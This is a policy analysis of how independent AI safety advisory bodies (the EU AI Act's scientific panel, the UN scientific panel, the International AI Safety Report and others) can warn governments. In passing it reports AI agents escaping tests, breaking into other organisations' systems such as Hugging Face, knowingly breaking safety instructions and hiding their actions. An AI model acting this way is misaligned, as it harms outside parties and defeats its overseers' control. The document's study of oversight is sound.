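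The last safeguard is a duty on ministers to say in writing what they will do about each recommendation. This only partly protects uptake, because ministers can still refuse, but they have to give a reason that others can check later. The drawbacks are mostly the time it takes officials and the risk that they get good at writing replies that commit nobody to anything.

### A climate adviser that ministers must answer

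Britain's Climate Change Committee works under several of these rules. Parliament created it in the Climate Change Act 2008, which also made limits on the country's emissions legally binding. The committee must report to Parliament every year on whether the government is keeping within those limits, and the government must reply. The government sent MPs its reply to the 2025 report, the UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025), that October. The next report, the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), reached Parliament on 24 June. According to the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026), it found that the government was moving too slowly and needed a more ambitious plan to electrify the country. MPs questioned the Climate Change Committee's chief executive about the report in September.

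That month the committee also gave ministers awkward advice about Heathrow airport. The government had signalled its support for a third runway and had just admitted that aviation emissions in 2050 would be 50% higher than previously thought, as Gabbatiss (2026) reported in *UK aviation emissions to be 50% higher than thought by 2050*. The transport department asked for the committee's view. The Climate Change Committee's *Advice to the UK Government on proposed Heathrow Airport expansion* said that the government could not expand the airport without making the aviation industry clean up its emissions, and called for laws to do this by 2050. On present trends, flights would produce 80% of Britain's carbon dioxide by then, according to a committee figure cited by Gabbatiss (2026) in *Heathrow expansion could push flights to ‘80% of UK emissions by 2050’*. The share is high partly because other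 industries should be emitting far less.

The department still had some influence over the timing. In June the Climate Change Committee (2026) told Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, that the publication date of its advice depended on when her draft policy went to Parliament. It warned her that the advice might miss the public consultation.

In November the committee's chair, Nigel Topping, wrote to Alexander again while her department was reviewing the rule that makes carmakers sell a rising share of electric vehicles each year. The Climate Change Committee's *Dual risk to climate targets and cost of living* (2026) announced his conclusion that Britain would probably miss its legal climate targets if ministers weakened the rule. He cited the government's own impact assessment, which implied that lower targets would make Britain burn another 15 million barrels of oil a year by 2030,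 at a cost of more than £1 billion. Ministers had not yet decided, so the warning could still influence them. It is hard to find an embedded unit in the British or European cases that has published anything similar about a pending decision.

The model has limits. The duty to answer covers the annual progress reports but not a letter like Topping's. The committee's main strength is that it judges the government against a numerical target that Parliament wrote into law, and this may also be hard to copy. Campaigners have twice persuaded the High Court that a government's climate plan fell short of the Act. No law specifies how safe AI has to be, so an AI institute would have no comparable target to judge ministers against unless Parliament set one.

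The committee's future is also uncertain. The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Zero sum game* (2026) concludes that the political consensus behind climate policy has broken down, and the Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act gives outside scientists a legal channel for warnings. Article 68 creates a panel of independent experts, and Article 90 lets the panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the panel can do this when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. It can also do so if it suspects that a model meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, which the law presumes for any model trained with more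 than 10^25 calculations.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. At least a simple majority of all members must approve it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do, counted from the day the alert is complete. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has the answer.
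4. The AI Office either uses its powers, for example by demanding documents or testing the model, or closes the alert.

The panel is well protected when it chooses a topic, because it can investigate without being asked. Its members cannot work for a company that provides AI models, and the Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone. The Commission may dismiss a member for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation does not let it dismiss one for an unwelcome opinion.

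The later stages are weaker. An alert needs a majority vote, which suits a danger that most experts accept, but early warnings tend to divide experts. If 24 of the panel's 60 members were convinced, they could ask for a company's documents, which takes a third of the panel, but they would be seven votes short of sending an alert. They also could not take confidential evidence to the press, and the regulation makes no provision for a minority opinion.

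The AI Office is also involved in much of the panel's work. It jointly runs the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members are paid for tasks the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The Commission decides every two years whether to reappoint them. When the AI Office refuses a request for documents, it must give the panel its reasons and tell the board of national governments, but the regulation requires neither step when the office closes an alert. Article 90, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after receiving an alert. By contrast, Britain's climate advisers can expect a written reply to their annual report.

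The panel started late. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for the year before that. But the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel did not exist for ten of those twelve months. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Most of the others are academics, according to the Commission.

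No qualified alert has become public. The panel's largest task has been helping the AI Office respond to several incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. It held a special meeting about them on 9 October and then suggested questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the AI Office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

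Panel members had little reason to send an alert about incidents that the AI Office was already investigating, so the lack of one doesn't suggest timidity. But without one, nobody knows how the AI Office would treat an alert it didn't want. The law might give it grounds not to act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape while their makers are still testing them.

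### Reports that no single government controls

The International AI Safety Report is more independent of any one government. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned it, and Bengio chairs it. Governments and international bodies nominate experts who comment on the drafts, but the independent writers decide the final text. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than a hundred contributors.

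More than thirty countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, including Britain, China and the EU. The United States had backed the first edition but not this one. The main advantage of the design is that the report came out anyway. The White House could reportedly stop CAISI's assessments, but it could only withhold US backing from this report.

The writers' freedom comes with limits. They review published research, so they can't warn about a model that only its developer and a government have seen. They also avoid recommending policies, which probably makes it easier for so many governments to support the report but keeps the writers from saying that any particular government is failing. AISI provides the secretariat, so the report still depends on one institute embedded in government for its staff.

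A newer United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has been blunter about a named company. The General Assembly created the panel of 40 independent experts in August 2025, with Bengio as a co-chair. Its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), examines the best known of the year's escapes, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The brief concludes that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel stresses that it is not predicting a severe loss of control. It published the brief in September, two months before AISI's directors sent a similar warning to Andy Burnham. The panel did not need a prime minister to want its warning, but no government has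 to reply to it.

Bengio sits on all three bodies, which is unsurprising because he is among the most cited scientists alive. But this overlap means their three warnings are not three independent pieces of evidence.

### A university as host

Singapore has tried a simpler way to separate its AI safety institute from government, by giving the role in 2024 to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Two government agencies had set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million. Its researchers work for the university, so a minister who disliked a paper would have to put pressure on the university, whose academics expect to publish.

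Such a minister would have plenty of ways to do that, because the state also funds the university and chose the centre for its role. The institute has worked mostly on methods, including joint exercises in which institutes from several countries tested AI agents in different languages. Nobody outside government has reported that it criticised Singapore's own policies or that officials stopped it from doing so. The design might protect a blunt researcher, but the institute hasn't yet published work that would test this.

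### What distance costs

The best argument against all this distance is that an institute might give up early access to models to become more independent, which could leave it with much less to warn about. AISI can look for flaws in models before their release because developers trust it with them and its staff can handle secrets. The UN panel could study the Hugging Face breach only after it had happened. A warning before release can prevent harm that a later warning could only limit.

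The EU's rules show how the two can conflict. A panel member who wants a company's documents needs the support of a third of the panel and the agreement of the AI Office, which weighs the request against the company's trade secrets. Only the member leading the task and two contributors may then read the documents, for a limited time. These limits are understandable, because companies would share less if all sixty panel members could read the documents and talk about them. But as a result, most members must vote on an alert without having seen the evidence.

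Being close to government doesn't guarantee access, though. AISI is part of the government and still lost early access to American models for 17 days in September and October 2026. The Office for Budget Responsibility is at arm's length from government but has a legal right to the Treasury's figures. Access also depends on the law and on what others are willing to share.

### Closure by vote and closure by order

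Independence doesn't guarantee a unit's survival either, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment showed. But an embedded unit can be even easier to close. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, the small team inside the American intelligence community that wrote *Global Trends*. This didn't require a vote in Congress. Her office said that the team's draft of the next edition broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. The public can't check this, because the draft reportedly was never published.

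Dawson argues that law and funding determine which foresight bodies last. His survey covers 79 of them in 52 countries. Leaving aside 13 international bodies, their founding dates look like this:

| Type | Listed | Before 2000 | 2000 to 2019 | 2020 or later | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units inside the executive | 39 | 6 | 10 | 18 | 5 |
| Publicly funded institutes | 16 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
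| Parliamentary bodies | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Commissioners for future generations | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Only 15% of the executive units date from before 2000, against 38% of the institutes. Dawson takes this as a sign that money from outside the annual budget helps a body survive. But most of the gap comes from the recent popularity of executive units. Among bodies with a known founding date before 2020, six of 16 executive units (38%) and six of 13 institutes (46%) date from before 2000. With numbers this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

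A more basic problem is that the survey lists mainly units that still exist. If governments had founded twenty executive units in the 1990s and closed eighteen, the table would show two, the same as if they had founded two and closed none. The survey still lists *Global Trends* as the National Intelligence Council's work and does not mention that the team that wrote it was closed. It also applies some categories loosely, counting a research centre directly under China's State Council as an institute outside the core executive.

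The closures that Dawson does describe fall on both sides. Brazil's government closed its strategic affairs secretariat in January 2023, at the start of a new presidential term. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, with the power to review bills. It let the office lapse in 2006 by failing to appoint a successor, though the office was not formally abolished until 2010. A law slows closure and requires a public vote, but anyone who controls a unit's money or appointments can largely shut it down without one.

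### Proposals for the two institutes

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, said that he would turn AISI into an arm's-length body and make companies' voluntary commitments on testing legally binding. Two years later the law had not appeared. If it had, AISI could have published its directors' letter of November 2026 without Burnham's approval. Burnham wanted the letter published, so the public would have read the same letter either way. The law would have mattered if he had been hoping for reassurance, because the directors would have known as they wrote that they could publish without his approval.

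MPs on the business committee want AISI to have a legal right of access to models. In September, that right would have given AISI grounds to demand the models that American developers were holding back, but AISI might not have received them any sooner. Parliament can forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but it can't stop the White House from asking an American company to wait. The company could have satisfied both governments by launching later in Britain.

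Cavanaugh and Camilleri would reduce the damage instead. They want AISI to help build a British industry of certified testing companies around Inspect, its free software for evaluating models, which testers in several countries already use. AISI would also do more research on unsolved problems, such as how to identify an AI agent and trace what it has done. These measures would not have restored access in September, but they would have given AISI more to do in the meantime. A larger number of competent testers would also make it harder to suppress a finding, because someone else could repeat the test once the model was on sale. The testers would still depend on AI developers for access to unreleased models.

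A bipartisan Senate bill of 2024 would have written CAISI, the American institute, into law, but Congress never passed it. A statute might have prevented the institute's two changes of name, but it would not have prevented the reported halt in June 2026 unless it included a duty to publish. Senator Budd's request that CAISI publish "to the extent possible" would have left officials to decide what was possible, and they were already allowing reports on Chinese models. A duty to publish a summary for every model tested, American or Chinese, would have constrained officials much more. They could still have withheld working attacks and unrepaired flaws, but to withhold the whole series on American models they would have had to break the law or persuade Congress to amend it.

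The proposals would do less to limit the US government's power over what AISI can test. Finland, Norway and twenty other countries have called for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), but the Trump administration opposes international rules.

They also concern AI models and the companies that make them, and none would require AISI to assess its own government. A duty like the Climate Change Committee's would have required somebody to report to Parliament, before November's cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, on whether departments could withstand attacks by the latest models. Ministers would have had to reply. Part of that report would have had to stay secret because attackers would read anything published.
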